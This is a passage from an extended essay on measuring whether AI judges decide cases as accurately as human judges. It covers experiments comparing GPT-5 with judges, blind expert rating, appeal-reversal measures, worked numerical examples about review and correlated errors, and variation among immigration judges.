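The judges seem to have avoided the Kansas cap deliberately. The designed answers called for it in 46% of their cases, and they applied it in 31%. They had just read a gruesome description of Parker's injuries, and many may have been unwilling to take half a million dollars away from her. Fourteen state supreme courts have gone further and struck down caps of this kind, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. Posner and Saran suggest that South Dakota's loose standard gave the judges "cover" for doing justice, or perhaps required them to do it.

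A formalist will answer that the legislature had already considered what was just and enacted a cap. Rodgers would have to pay about half of the $750,000 himself, so generosity towards Parker would be partly at his expense. He was also entitled to have the amount he owed determined by law, and it's not obvious that a judge's reaction to a medical report is a better guide. The same dispute arises over New York's bail judges. Posner and Saran point out in *Judge AI* that many of them considered the seriousness of the charge, although the statute allowed them to consider only the risk of flight.

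The judges' accuracy depends on which side of this argument is right. Posner and Saran report how many judges and runs chose each state, so readers can rescore the same decisions under several definitions of a right answer. The table weights Wyoming and South Dakota equally.

| What counts as right | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident state in Wyoming, shared home state in South Dakota (the experiment's definition) | 61% | 100% |
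| Accident state in Wyoming, either state in South Dakota | 88% | 100% |
| Accident state in Wyoming, full damages in South Dakota | 73% | 75% |
| Full damages in both | 69% | 50% |

GPT-5 wins easily by the experiment's definition, roughly ties if the standard is an invitation to do justice, and loses if justice always means full compensation. Hardly any realist would defend the bottom row as it stands, since judges following it would ignore a clear rule whenever they disliked the outcome. But it shows that the ranking depends on a theory of law as well as on the decisions.

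The capability premise doesn't help to choose the theory. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, OpenAI's models rose from 90% to 100% on the experiment's definition. On the bottom row's definition they fell from about 60% to 50%, because GPT-4o had sometimes avoided the cap, so a realist could fairly say that the models were getting worse.

Wisdom doesn't explain all of the judges' departures, though. In South Dakota, 26 judges missed the designed answer, and according to Posner and Saran 14 of them made the same legal mistake. These judges reasoned that the friends had no shared home state because Rodgers moved away after the crash, but the test looks at where people lived at the time of the accident. The mistake looks much more like confusion than a pretext for helping Parker, because it appears at about the same rate in the wrong answers that gave her full damages (9 of 17) as in those that cut them (5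 of 9).

For 33 judges, the designed answer was also the one that gave full compensation, yet ten of them imposed the cap. Most of the ten can be defended on the ground that South Dakota's standard allowed either answer, and Posner and Saran quote one such opinion as a reasonable exercise of judgment. Yet that opinion suggests that Rodgers may have lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, which their own appendix lists as a factual error. No theory of law can defend the three of 31 judges in the war-crimes appeal who voted to reverse although their written reasons supported upholding the conviction.

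Two judges in Wyoming gave the clearest examples of principled departure. Their rule required the cap, but both openly invoked a public policy exception and refused to apply it. A lawyer for Rodgers could appeal against that reasoning. Two judges out of 61 are weak support for a defence of human judging, but they did what realists say good judges do, which GPT-5 never did.

Posner has another argument for the judges, which rests on the students. If GPT-4o decides the war-crimes case as law students do, then anyone who thinks it judged better than the professionals seems to be committed to thinking that students would make better judges. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a lecture in April 2026, as reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

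Most people would rather have an experienced judge than a law student decide their case, but that doesn't show that judges apply precedent better. Experienced judges are better than students at running a hearing, spotting a lawyer's bluff and knowing which documents to read first. They may still read precedents less carefully than they did as students. The argument requires that experience improved judges on the point where they differ from students, and the experiment can't show that. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran admit that there is "no objective standard" for saying whose decisions were superior.

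### Asking experts who don't know the author

If a designed answer tacitly assumes a theory of law, experienced lawyers could instead read the decisions and say which they prefer. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes such a test, the Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average practitioners perform the same ten tasks. A panel of experts grades the results without knowing which are the program's, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average human.

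For judges, the tasks would be written opinions, the panel might consist of retired judges, and the criterion would be persuasion. Volokh chooses persuasion over correctness because people disagree about what is correct, and because one person can find several answers defensible. Each panellist can still say whether an opinion led them to agree with its result. (Finding facts is different, and for that Volokh would use recorded testimony from witnesses who are lying, honest or mistaken.)

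The same idea gives the program a way to decide cases. For every possible result *r*, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can, M(*r*). It then estimates how persuasive each opinion is, P(M(*r*)), and picks the result with the highest score:

decision = the *r* for which P(M(*r*)) is greatest

Hasday objects that an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. Suppose a father pushes a baby stroller through a park where a sign forbids vehicles. A brilliant opinion in favour of fining him might move a reader from certainty that he should go free to thinking the case is close, while one curt line in his favour would change nobody's mind. The brilliant opinion would then be more persuasive, even though the reader still thinks it wrong. But Volokh had already defined persuasion in a footnote as getting the reader to agree with the opinion, whatever the reader thought before, so the curt line would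 count as more persuasive.

A worse problem is that the more skilled the program is, the better it can argue for either side. Suppose it can write an opinion for the tenant that persuades 81% of retired judges, and one for the landlord that would have persuaded 79%. If it rules for the tenant, the panel will be satisfied, but the panel would have been nearly as satisfied if she had lost her home. A high score is therefore mainly evidence that the program writes persuasive opinions, and only weak evidence that the tenant should have won. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation after decades of practice, and they may well resist the ordinary kind. But it would be safer to show them the best opinion on each side before they vote, just as judges already read briefs from both sides before they rule.

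Hasday also doubts that people would agree on who the experts are. Such disagreement matters because, in the accident case, a panel of formalists and a panel of realists could read the same 61 opinions and pick different winners.

The closest thing to a test of blind rating comes from teaching. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors who taught contract law from the same casebook. The professors supplied 40 questions like those students ask in office hours, and each wrote short answers to some of them. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, also answered the questions. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons, each between two unlabelled answers, and chose the one they would rather give a student.

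The AI answers beat the professors' answers in 75.33% of comparisons. The professors flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, against 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. The rate for individual professors' answers ranged from 1% to nearly 40%, and the best professor was about as good as the AI systems. But all 16 raters preferred the AI answers overall, and the AI advantage was similar for questions of recall, hypothetical cases and policy. Longer answers tended to win, though Salinas and colleagues found that length and other features of style explained only part of the advantage.

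They also argue that the raters shared a professional standard, because two raters who saw the same pair tended to agree. Raters agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions and between 65% and 68% of the time on the other types. The figures for the other types are weaker evidence than they look, because two people who each picked the AI answer three times in four, but whose choices were otherwise unrelated, would agree about 63% of the time.

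The result is striking for contracts tutoring, but tutoring is different from judging. The professors weren't asked which answer was correct. A good answer to a student often lays out both sides of an open question, and, as Salinas and colleagues point out, two opposite answers can both be excellent. The judge in the tenant's case has to decide whether the tenant keeps her home. The study's questions also came with settled facts, so nobody had to decide whether the heating really broke in November, and nobody lost anything if the answer was wrong. The study is good evidence that AI can explain law in a way lawyers respect, which is part of writing reasons for a judgment, but it doesn't show that AI picks the right winner.

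### Whose decisions survive an appeal

Hasday would rather keep accuracy as the goal and use higher courts' decisions to measure it, since legal systems already treat these, at least officially, as more accurate than lower courts' decisions. The test would assign cases at random to human and AI judges at the same level, then compare how often the human judges above them agree with each group. If appeal courts reversed 12% of the human decisions and 7% of the AI ones, the AI judges would be more accurate by the legal system's own standard. The rate at which losing parties appeal would also be evidence, since appeals cost money and parties have little reason to pursue one they expect to lose.

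This works best when the appeal court sees everything that the lower judge saw. Hasday suggests using it for motions to dismiss a case and motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), which American judges usually decide on paper. It doesn't work for decisions that depend on whether a witness seemed honest, because the appeal judges weren't in the room. It also doesn't work well for a supreme court that chooses its own cases, because the court takes only a small and unusual fraction of them. So Hasday would have it hear some cases at random.

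Even paper cases present difficulties. Appeal judges who know that a machine made the decision may read it more suspiciously, or less carefully, so somebody would have to hide who made it. And on matters of discretion, an appeal court often upholds a decision it wouldn't have made itself, as long as the decision was within reasonable limits. If a landlord appealed against the six weeks a tenant was given to leave, the court might let it stand even if it thought four weeks was enough. If most such decisions survive appeal, that may only mean that the lower judge avoided extremes.

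Measuring accuracy by appeal outcomes also assumes the appeal judges' theory of law. Suppose the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment were a real appeal court. Most of those who saw the version where precedent supported convicting Horvat would have reversed a trial-level AI that followed the precedent. Hasday's method would then count the AI's decision as an error, even though a formalist would consider it correct. Had the students been the appeal court, they would nearly always have upheld the same decision. The method can show that AI judges give a legal system more of what its senior judges want, but not that an AI judge is right where those senior judges are wrong, so it would stop being informative once AI became better than all of them.

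Still, it is probably the most useful of the measures for a court that has to choose between judges now, because a losing party can already appeal on the same basis. So far it is only a proposal, and nobody has tried it with AI judges whose decisions are binding.

### Questions the rules leave open

All of these measures assume that the judge has an answer to find, or at least one that the right people would converge on. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen argue that legal meaning is partly normative, so working out what a legal text means involves judging what it ought to mean. If they are right, some of the answer doesn't exist until somebody with authority supplies it.

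An American appeal judge had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and asked an AI model, as the University of Chicago Law School recounts. The judge found the answer helpful, though the case was decided on other grounds. A model trained on billions of sentences may well be a better guide than any judge to how people use the word. But the court also has to decide who should bear the cost when a policy is unclear, the company that wrote it or the customer who signed it. American courts often put the cost on the company for reasons of fairness, which can't be found by studying how people use words. Similarly, how people talk about boilers and how cold a landlord may lawfully leave a family are both relevant to the meaning of "in repair".

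*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues against the scholars and judges who recommend this use of AI, and concludes that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". The "yet" implies that better models could be. The normative point doesn't depend on how good the models are, but it doesn't automatically favour humans either. An AI system can weigh fairness to the customer, or at least produce a decision that reflects some weighting of it, but it can't be more accurate than a human about a choice that has no answer beforehand.

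The weighting also varies greatly from one model to another. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five leading models a classic question of contract theory. Suppose someone promises to sell you something and then gets a better offer. Should they break the contract if they can compensate you fully and still make more money? Some legal economists say yes, because nobody ends up worse off. Others think the seller should keep the promise.

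The study covered 158,388 such decisions. According to Vanderbilt Law School's summary, *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time in the basic version, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Adding a clause that fixed the damages in advance raised the rate at which the models recommended a breach by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Telling the models to act as attorneys made some more likely to recommend a breach and others less likely.

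This is advice to a client, not a judgment, and a court would normally face the question only after the contract had been broken. Even so, GPT-5 took the same side every time. It had followed the law 200 times out of 200 in the accident case, but that formalism does not indicate what it will do when the law permits either course. Human judges also differ about promises, but a litigant who draws a judge with one view today may draw a judge with another next time. A court system that bought a single model would apply the same view of promises to everyone, and it would have chosen that view, perhaps without noticing, when it chose the supplier.

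## From winning some cases to keeping human judges

Human judges sometimes do better than machines. About six of the 62 bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on the risk score, and a realist could say that the two Wyoming judges who openly refused to cap Parker's damages did better than GPT-5. But even if humans decide some cases better and will continue to for years, it doesn't follow that they should decide cases, or even those particular cases.

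The argument needs two more premises. First, before anyone knows the right answer, somebody has to be able to pick out the cases that humans will decide better. Second, if a human reviews the AI's decisions, the review has to correct more errors than it introduces.

### A thousand cases

Imagine a court with 1,000 eviction cases, each of which either the landlord or the tenant must win. A human judge and an AI judge separately decide every case. Suppose also that each case has a right answer, which is a generous assumption given how much lawyers disagree about what a right answer is. All the numbers are invented.

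| | Today's AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 790 | 835 |
| Only the AI right | 110 | 135 |
| Only the human right | 60 | 15 |
| Neither right | 40 | 15 |
| Right answers, humans alone | 850 | 850 |
| Right answers, AI alone | 900 | 970 |
| Right answers, perfect assignment | 960 | 985 |

With today's AI, a perfect clerk who sent each case to whichever judge would get it right would bring the court to 960 correct decisions, 60 more than the AI reaches alone. Human judges can therefore add at most 60 correct decisions in this court, and only if somebody can tell which cases those are.

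Suppose a second human judge reviews every case on which the first two disagree. There are 170 of these, since with only two possible results the judges disagree exactly when one of them is right. (They agree in the 40 cases that both get wrong, so the reviewer never sees those.) If the reviewer picks the right side in a share *p* of the disagreements, the court gets 790 + 170*p* right answers. That beats the AI alone only if

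790 + 170*p* > 900,

so *p* has to be more than 110/170, or about 65%.

A reviewer would score about 65% by backing the AI every time, without reading any of the files. Tossing a coin would bring the court to 875, and always backing the human colleague would bring it to 850. To add anything, the reviewer has to recognise which cases the AI got wrong.

Say the reviewer rescues a share *r* of the 60 cases that only the human got right, and spoils a share *s* of the 110 that only the AI got right. The review helps if

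60*r* > 110*s*.

A fairly good reviewer might rescue 80% and spoil 30%. That adds 48 right answers and removes 33, so the court ends up with 915.

Now the AI improves but the human judges do not. The AI is right in 135 of the 150 remaining disagreements, so review helps only if the reviewer is right in more than 90% of them. With the same skill as before, the reviewer corrects 12 of the AI's errors but overturns about 40 of its right answers, and the court drops from 970 right answers to about 942. The condition for review to help is now 15*r* > 135*s*, which means the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. With today's AI, a little under twice as likely was enough.

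Humans still do better than the AI on 15 cases in this court, so it is true that they decide some cases better. But giving this reviewer the last word would result in nearly 30 fewer right answers. Real reviewers may well be worse, since most of the bail judges seem to have lost accuracy by overriding the score. A reviewer who approves whatever the AI produces is exactly as accurate as the AI, but adds expense.

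### Sorting cases in advance

A court could instead decide at the start which cases go to a human. This is easier than review because nobody has to know who is right in any particular case. The court only needs a recognisable group of cases in which human wins outnumber AI wins.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases involve an unusual kind of tenancy, and that only the human is right in 20 of them and only the AI in 8. Sending all 100 to humans gains 12 right answers. If, with the improved AI, only the human is right in 5 and only the AI in 10, the same rule loses 5 right answers. The court would therefore have to recheck its sorting rule whenever it changed the model.

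The group also has to be identifiable before the hearing. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues that people want judges to have a conscience as well as legal skill, meaning the capacity to notice when a mechanically correct result is unacceptable. Conscience matters little in most cases but is decisive in some, and those can look routine at first. The tenant's file might show only three months of arrears. If she mentions halfway through the hearing that the landlord's agent told her to stop paying until somebody fixed the boiler, the case is no longer routine, but the court has already assigned it to a human or an AI judge.

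Perhaps the parties could decide which cases go to a human judge. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, describes a tiered design in which AI decides low-level claims and a losing party can appeal to a human. But nearly everyone who is about to lose a home has a reason to appeal, whether or not the AI made a mistake. A fee would reduce the number of appeals, but whether someone appealed would then depend as much on their wealth as on the merit of their case.

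### Facts outside the record

Human judges may continue to outperform AI in cases where the important facts never reach the file. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect AI judges to neglect things like sincerity and remorse, which are hard to capture as data. They compare this to a man who looks for his keys only where the light is.

Courts should not want all of this advantage. A judge who happens to know that a landlord has a bad reputation in the neighbourhood has information that the AI lacks, but the landlord had no chance to answer it, and courts generally require judges to decide on the evidence before them. The rest of the advantage comes from what judges learn in the courtroom, including the answers to questions that only a curious judge would think to ask. An AI that only reads what the parties upload will miss this valuable information,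 though one that can hold a hearing and ask its own questions might get it.

The gap could also close without any improvement in the AI. Re and Solow-Niederman point to the old requirement in some murder laws that the killer had a "malignant heart". If machines handled everything else in a murder trial cheaply and well, keeping a human for that one question would start to look inefficient, and a legislature might redefine murder in terms that a machine can measure. AI judges would then score better on murder cases because those cases would no longer require a judgment that AI makes badly.

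### New cases and changing law

Novel cases seem to offer a stronger reason to keep human judges. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, explain why law is hard for language models even when a case isn't especially new. An earlier decision can match the wording of a question almost perfectly but be worthless because a later court overruled it. The facts of a new case rarely match any single precedent, so the answer usually combines several, weighted by how similar they are to the case. Models also generally do worse on material unlike their training data.

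Crootof puts it more strongly and calls AI "brittle". The word comes from the military analyst Paul Scharre, who meant that machines can't step outside their instructions and use common sense. That was a fair description in 2019. It is much less fair to models that prove open theorems, although new legal arguments, unlike new proofs, don't come with a way to check them.

Judges face two kinds of novelty. Sometimes the facts are new but the law isn't, as in the first case in which a faulty phone app locks a tenant out of her flat. The judge has to extend an old rule about keys, and there is no obvious reason a model couldn't become good at that. At other times the facts are familiar but the law ought to change. Suppose courts have held for forty years that a boiler that works on some days counts as "in repair", and a judge decides that this is no longer a decent way to treat people.

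Re and Solow-Niederman are mainly concerned with this second kind of change. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretion and moral judgment in the individual case, from codified justice, which applies standard rules uniformly. Human judges grow older, have experiences that no lawmaker planned, and eventually retire and are replaced by people with different experiences. The United States Supreme Court seemed to change its outlook at once after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again after publicity about abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison. An AI judge might never shift like this, or might shift in a way that nobody accepted as legitimate. The philosopher Janna van Grunsven makes a related argument in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (2026). She argues that modern law is meant to help people get better at seeing what matters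 morally, and that AI judging threatens to disrupt this.

Developers now replace their leading models every few months, which weakens the fear that AI judges will stay frozen. But these changes come when a company finishes training a new model, so how an AI judge decides cases about boilers may change without any tenant having argued the point. Crootof's concern about "lock-in" also still applies, at least where a court writes its rules and procedures into software, because changing a coded rule takes a technical project as well as a legal argument. Re and Solow-Niederman consider programming equity into the system and updating it periodically, but they doubt that a democracy could easily agree on what to include.

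However, this argument is hard to test as a claim about accuracy. When the judge departs from forty years of boiler cases, the decision is a mistake by any test based on existing law. If other courts follow it, the same decision later counts as right. Comparisons on past cases therefore can't show whether humans have this advantage. Judges have also used their freedom to make the law worse.

Most eviction cases don't change the law. The argument is strongest for the higher courts, where a single decision can bind all the courts below. It also supports keeping a way for tenants with good new arguments to reach those higher courts.

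### Litigants who learn the model

If a court's AI judge is a commercial model, or is much like one, a landlord's lawyer can run the same eviction through the commercial model two hundred times in an afternoon, wording the letter to the tenant differently each time, and file the version that won most often. The lawyer can't do this with a human judge. Volokh, who is otherwise friendly to AI judges, discusses hacking and "glitch-exploiting" among the problems they would face.

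Recent research shows the sort of weakness a lawyer might find in a model. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research (research on preventing harm from AI systems) experienced researchers prefer. Swapping the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. If a court's model favoured whichever brief it read first, any lawyer who learned this would try to have their brief read first.

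Lawyers also study human judges' quirks, and choose their courts accordingly when they can. But they can't run experiments on a judge, and what they learn about one judge helps only in front of that judge. If every court used the same model, a quirk found once could be exploited in every courtroom. This would also favour a landlord who files a thousand evictions a year over a tenant who will only ever face one, since only the landlord has a reason to pay someone to look for quirks.

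A court can easily fix a weakness it knows about. Baig and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, and a court could do the same with briefs. Weaknesses that litigants find first are a bigger problem. In the invented court, the AI got 900 answers right from court papers that nobody had written with the model in mind. If landlords' lawyers learned to turn 60 of those answers into wrong ones, the AI would fall to 840, below the human judges' 850.

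### The same mistake thousands of times

Two courts can make equally many mistakes and still differ a great deal in how the mistakes are spread. Suppose that judges decide 10,000 evictions and get each one wrong with probability 10%. On average, 1,000 come out wrong. The spread around that average, measured by its standard deviation, is

√( *N* × *q* × (1 − *q*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*) ),

where *N* is the number of cases, *q* is the chance of an error in each, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in any two cases. If errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and the standard deviation is 30, so the total will nearly always fall between about 900 and 1,100. With a *ρ* of just 0.1, it is about 950. The court might then get almost everything right, or it might get several thousand cases wrong.

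Using one model everywhere raises *ρ*. If the model misreads the rule on notices sent by text message, every tenant who got such a notice loses, and because the decisions all match, nothing looks wrong. A hundred human judges would probably read the rule differently, and their conflicting decisions would give an appeal court a reason to step in.

Human errors aren't independent either. In the car-accident experiment, more than half of the South Dakota judges who missed the designed answer had made the same legal mistake. Crootof cites research on juvenile courts in Louisiana which found that sentences rose in the week after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. An error repeated by one system is also easier to fix once found, because one correction applies to every future case, whereas a hundred judges would each have to be corrected. The correction still comes too late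 for tenants who have already moved out. This suggests that how quickly a court detects errors matters more than who decides each case, and a court can detect errors without having humans decide all 10,000.

### Where experts still lead

Direct evidence on courts is thin, but two studies from August 2026 compared leading models with human experts on work that has no answer key. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 business tasks based on cases from their own careers. Two experts graded each answer without knowing its source. An answer solved the task if it met at least 60% of a checklist by the task's author and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks. The experts also wrote answers to 33 of the 413 tasks, and those answers succeeded 92.4% of the time.

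The gap between the experts and Fable 5 is probably smaller than it looks. The experts who wrote the 33 human answers also wrote the questions and the checklists, so they knew what the graders would be looking for. Arnal and colleagues had also told them to rewrite each task until a smaller AI model failed to meet more than 60% of its checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. On general quality, the experts averaged 4.33 and Fable 5 averaged 4.14 across the full set. Nearly all the difference was on the checklists, where the experts met 94.9% of the points and Fable 5 met 61.9%. A court that compared humans with AI only on cases that some AI had already handled badly would also find that humans did well.

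Still, the models often left out points that experienced people thought essential. A judge setting an eviction date has to think of such points unprompted, so the result has some bearing on courts. Other features of the study are less applicable to courts. Its tasks supplied all the facts, while much of a trial judge's work is finding them. The experts were also writing about their own specialities, whereas a judge may hear a boiler dispute and a partnership dispute on the same day.

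The other study, *TASTE*, comes closer to judging because the model has to choose between two sides, in this case 92 pairs of research proposals. Fable 5 picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues put experienced researchers at about 77%. The tested models were released over about ten months, so as of August this skill had improved little even as models became more capable in other areas.

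But "right" in this test means agreeing with one researcher who was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart out of five. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had written little reasoning and had no web search, so neither was judging under the best conditions.

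How agreement rose is more useful to courts than the 77%. Pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement afterwards was 49%. But agreement reached 68% among judgments that the researchers still held with strong confidence after talking. Letting judges override the AI only when they have discussed a case with a colleague and remain sure may therefore partly help to pick out the cases humans will win. The evidence is weak, because two people can agree and both be wrong, and because it rests on 65 comparisons among ten researchers. This approach would also favour panels over the single judge who hears most evictions.

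Models do succeed at some of what people call research judgment. *LigBench* (2026) had PhD-level AI researchers compare 100 pairs of research ideas and found that a language model's choices agreed substantially with theirs, most of all on how much an idea would contribute. The two tests differ in subject and method, and it isn't clear which difference matters. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt any prediction, favorable or unfavorable, about how a model would judge evictions based on how it judges research.

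### Gaps that nobody can yet measure

An engineer could treat all these human advantages as a list of things to fix. The engineer could give the system a camera, let it ask questions, train it on the newest decisions, test it against attacks before litigants try them, and have several different models vote. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who defend human judges on other grounds, expect arguments based on outcomes to weaken as the technology improves.

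Woods, in *Robophobia*, adds that people hold machines to a standard they would never apply to one another. Woods asks whether an algorithm does better than what it would replace, which a list of its flaws can't show. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut the programme down. Crashes involving human drivers killed about a thousand people in the state that year, but the governor announced no change of policy. A court would be applying much the same double standard if it rejected the AI in the invented example for getting 100 cases wrong and kept human judges who get 150 wrong.

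Woods is right about the comparison, but someone has to be able to make it. Road deaths are easy to count. Legal work is hard to evaluate even afterwards, as Koenecke and colleagues point out, and the people who depend on it usually can't tell good work from bad. So a gap could close without anyone knowing, or a court could wrongly believe it had closed.

Rare cases make this worse. If an AI judge makes no mistakes in *n* checked cases of some kind, the court can be 95% confident only that its error rate on that kind is below about 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 consecutive cases without an error. If that kind of case comes up five times a year, the checking would take sixty years, and the model would be out of use long before it finished.

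The tests are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* took more than 4,000 hours of expert time, and Arnal and colleagues warn that adding newer models gets harder as the team loses access to the original experts. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models within months, and nobody knows how large the gap is for those.

So there is a case for safeguards while the AI may be better but nobody can show it. A mistake would also be hard to undo, because a court that had let its judges go couldn't quickly get them back. Re and Solow-Niederman warn that courts may adopt a system because of promised improvements, and that its developers lose much of their reason to deliver them once it is in use.

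If humans remained the only judges, the invented court would get 50 fewer cases right per thousand today and 120 fewer once the AI improves, which is a lot to give up for caution. A safeguard that sacrifices fewer right answers would be to let the AI decide and have human judges also decide a random 100 of the 1,000 cases without seeing its answers. The judges would disagree with today's AI in about 17 of the 100. The court could suspend those evictions while a panel reviewed them, and the panel would have a decent chance of spotting a cluster of tenants who had all received their notices by text message. Deciding the sample cases would also keep some judges in practice.

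Anyone who defends such a safeguard on grounds of accuracy should say what evidence would justify ending it, such as several years in which the panel hardly ever sided with the human. Otherwise "nobody has verified it yet" could justify keeping human judges forever. Some questions have no right answer, such as how many cold days a tenant should have to put up with. That evidence will never come for these questions, so anyone who wants humans to answer them needs a reason other than accuracy.

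## The typical judge as the standard

Nobody can prove that six weeks was the right amount of time to give the tenant, and few people would expect a judge to try. Most would ask instead whether a competent judge could reasonably have chosen six weeks. Courts depend on judges who are good enough rather than perfect, so it seems natural to hold a machine to the standard of the typical judge, which usually means the median judge.

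People who appeal to the median judge may be making any of three claims:

- An AI judge must be at least as good as the median judge before it may decide cases.
- The median judge is good enough, so courts have no need to replace human judges.
- What typical judges would decide helps to settle what the right decision is.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Only the claim that the median judge is good enough is a reason to refuse an AI judge that performs better.

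### A bar that AI can pass

Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues cases before the United States Supreme Court, proposed the median judge as a test for AI in June 2024. According to Hasday, he left it to law professors to build a benchmark showing whether an AI is "as accurate as the median human judge, at least in ordinary cases". The proposal suits his argument for AI judges. If the median judge gets 80% of cases right and an AI gets 81%, anyone who accepts the median as the standard needs a reason other than accuracy to reject the AI. Meeting the standard wouldn't by itself oblige courts to use AI, but an AI judge would probably be much cheaper and faster than a human one, so equal accuracy would tend to favour the AI.

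Unikowsky also ran his own test, giving Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, the briefs in all 37 cases the Supreme Court had decided after full argument so far that term. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?*, he reports that Claude decided 27 of them (73%) as the Court did. In the other ten, he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. He concluded that Claude was "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right now".

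The test doesn't show that Claude passed his own bar. No other human judges decided the same 37 cases from the same briefs, so we can't tell whether the median judge would have matched the Court 20 times or 35. A match rate of 73% was not new, either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* recalls an algorithm from about 2016 that predicted roughly 70% of the Court's cases, while the best human players in a prediction league managed up to 85%. (The same piece recounts that Justice Alito later asked Unikowsky, in the middle of an argument, whether the Court should ask Claude to decide the case. He said no, which was probably wise.)

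A model can also agree with judges for reasons other than legal skill. *Predicting the Court* tested GPT-5 and three other models on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. Much of the models' accuracy in predicting individual justices reflected the usual ideological alignments on the Court rather than analysis of the case.

So Unikowsky's evidence did not fully support his conclusion. This does little to strengthen the case for keeping human judges, because models have improved a great deal since 2024.

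### Nine judges and one AI

Suppose a court has nine judges, who decide 60, 68, 74, 78, 80, 82, 84, 88 and 94% of their cases correctly. The median is 80% and the mean is 78.7%. An AI judge that gets 81% right beats both. If each judge hears 100 cases, the humans get 708 of the 900 right, and the AI would get 729 of the same 900 right.

That gain of 21 is the net result of 45 more right decisions for people who would have come before the five weaker judges and 24 fewer for people who would have come before the four best. But nobody knows in advance which judge they will get, so before the draw everyone has a 78.7% chance of a right decision from the human judges and an 81% chance from the AI. The median judge's 80% is the chance only for the one litigant in nine who gets that judge.

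The court would do better still by replacing only the five weaker judges, which would bring it to 753 right decisions, but it would have to know who they are. With ordinary statistical methods, about 50 checked cases each from the judge and the AI would show that the 94% judge is better than the AI, and about 35 each would show that the 60% judge is worse. Telling the 82% judge from the AI would take more than 11,000 cases each. A court could therefore identify its best and worst judges fairly quickly, but it would mostly be guessing about the judges in between.

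The median also ignores how bad the worst judges are. If the weakest judge got 20% right instead of 60%, 40 more people would receive a wrong decision, and the median would still be 80%. An AI that got 79% right would then fail Unikowsky's test, although it would get 43 more cases right than the human judges. The mean is the better benchmark for anyone who cares about the number of right decisions.

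### How far apart real judges are

The best-known evidence of how widely judges differ comes from asylum cases in American immigration courts. TRAC, a research project that publishes data on these courts, explains in *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) that judges in the same court can be compared because the government says it assigns their cases at random. If so, judges who each decide a hundred or more cases should receive roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, and large differences in their decisions must come from something else.

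Asylum grant rates differ greatly between judges in the same city. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), which covers six years of decisions, one San Francisco judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. In New York, the highest and lowest rates were 92.4% and 2.6%.

These figures give a rough minimum for the judges' error rates, even though nobody knows which claims deserved to succeed. If *t* is the share that deserved asylum, the generous San Francisco judge must have been wrong in at least 97.1% − *t* of cases, and the strict one in at least *t* − 4.8%. These add up to 92.3% whatever *t* is, so on average the two judges were wrong in at least 46% of their cases, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins.

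The calculation assumes that each claim has one right answer and that the two caseloads were equivalent. TRAC warns that some judges have specialised caseloads, and the law may have changed between one judge's cases and another's. San Francisco had 50 judges in the 2024 figures, and a large group is more likely to contain extremes. Among Tucson's five judges, the highest and lowest were only 16 percentage points apart, but among El Paso's five the gap was 66 points.

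The figures don't identify the judge with median accuracy. A judge who grants half of all claims is near the middle in generosity but may be granting the wrong half. Ranking judges by anything other than accuracy also changes who is in the middle. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, bases a case for AI judges on predictability, and a judge with average accuracy might be the most predictable one. Even a ranking by strictness doesn't hold in every case. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes research on more than 2,900 cases in which several judges voted on the same defendant. The judges who voted for a tough sentence were stricter on average than those who didn't, but there were exceptions, so the judge in the middle can change from one case to the next.

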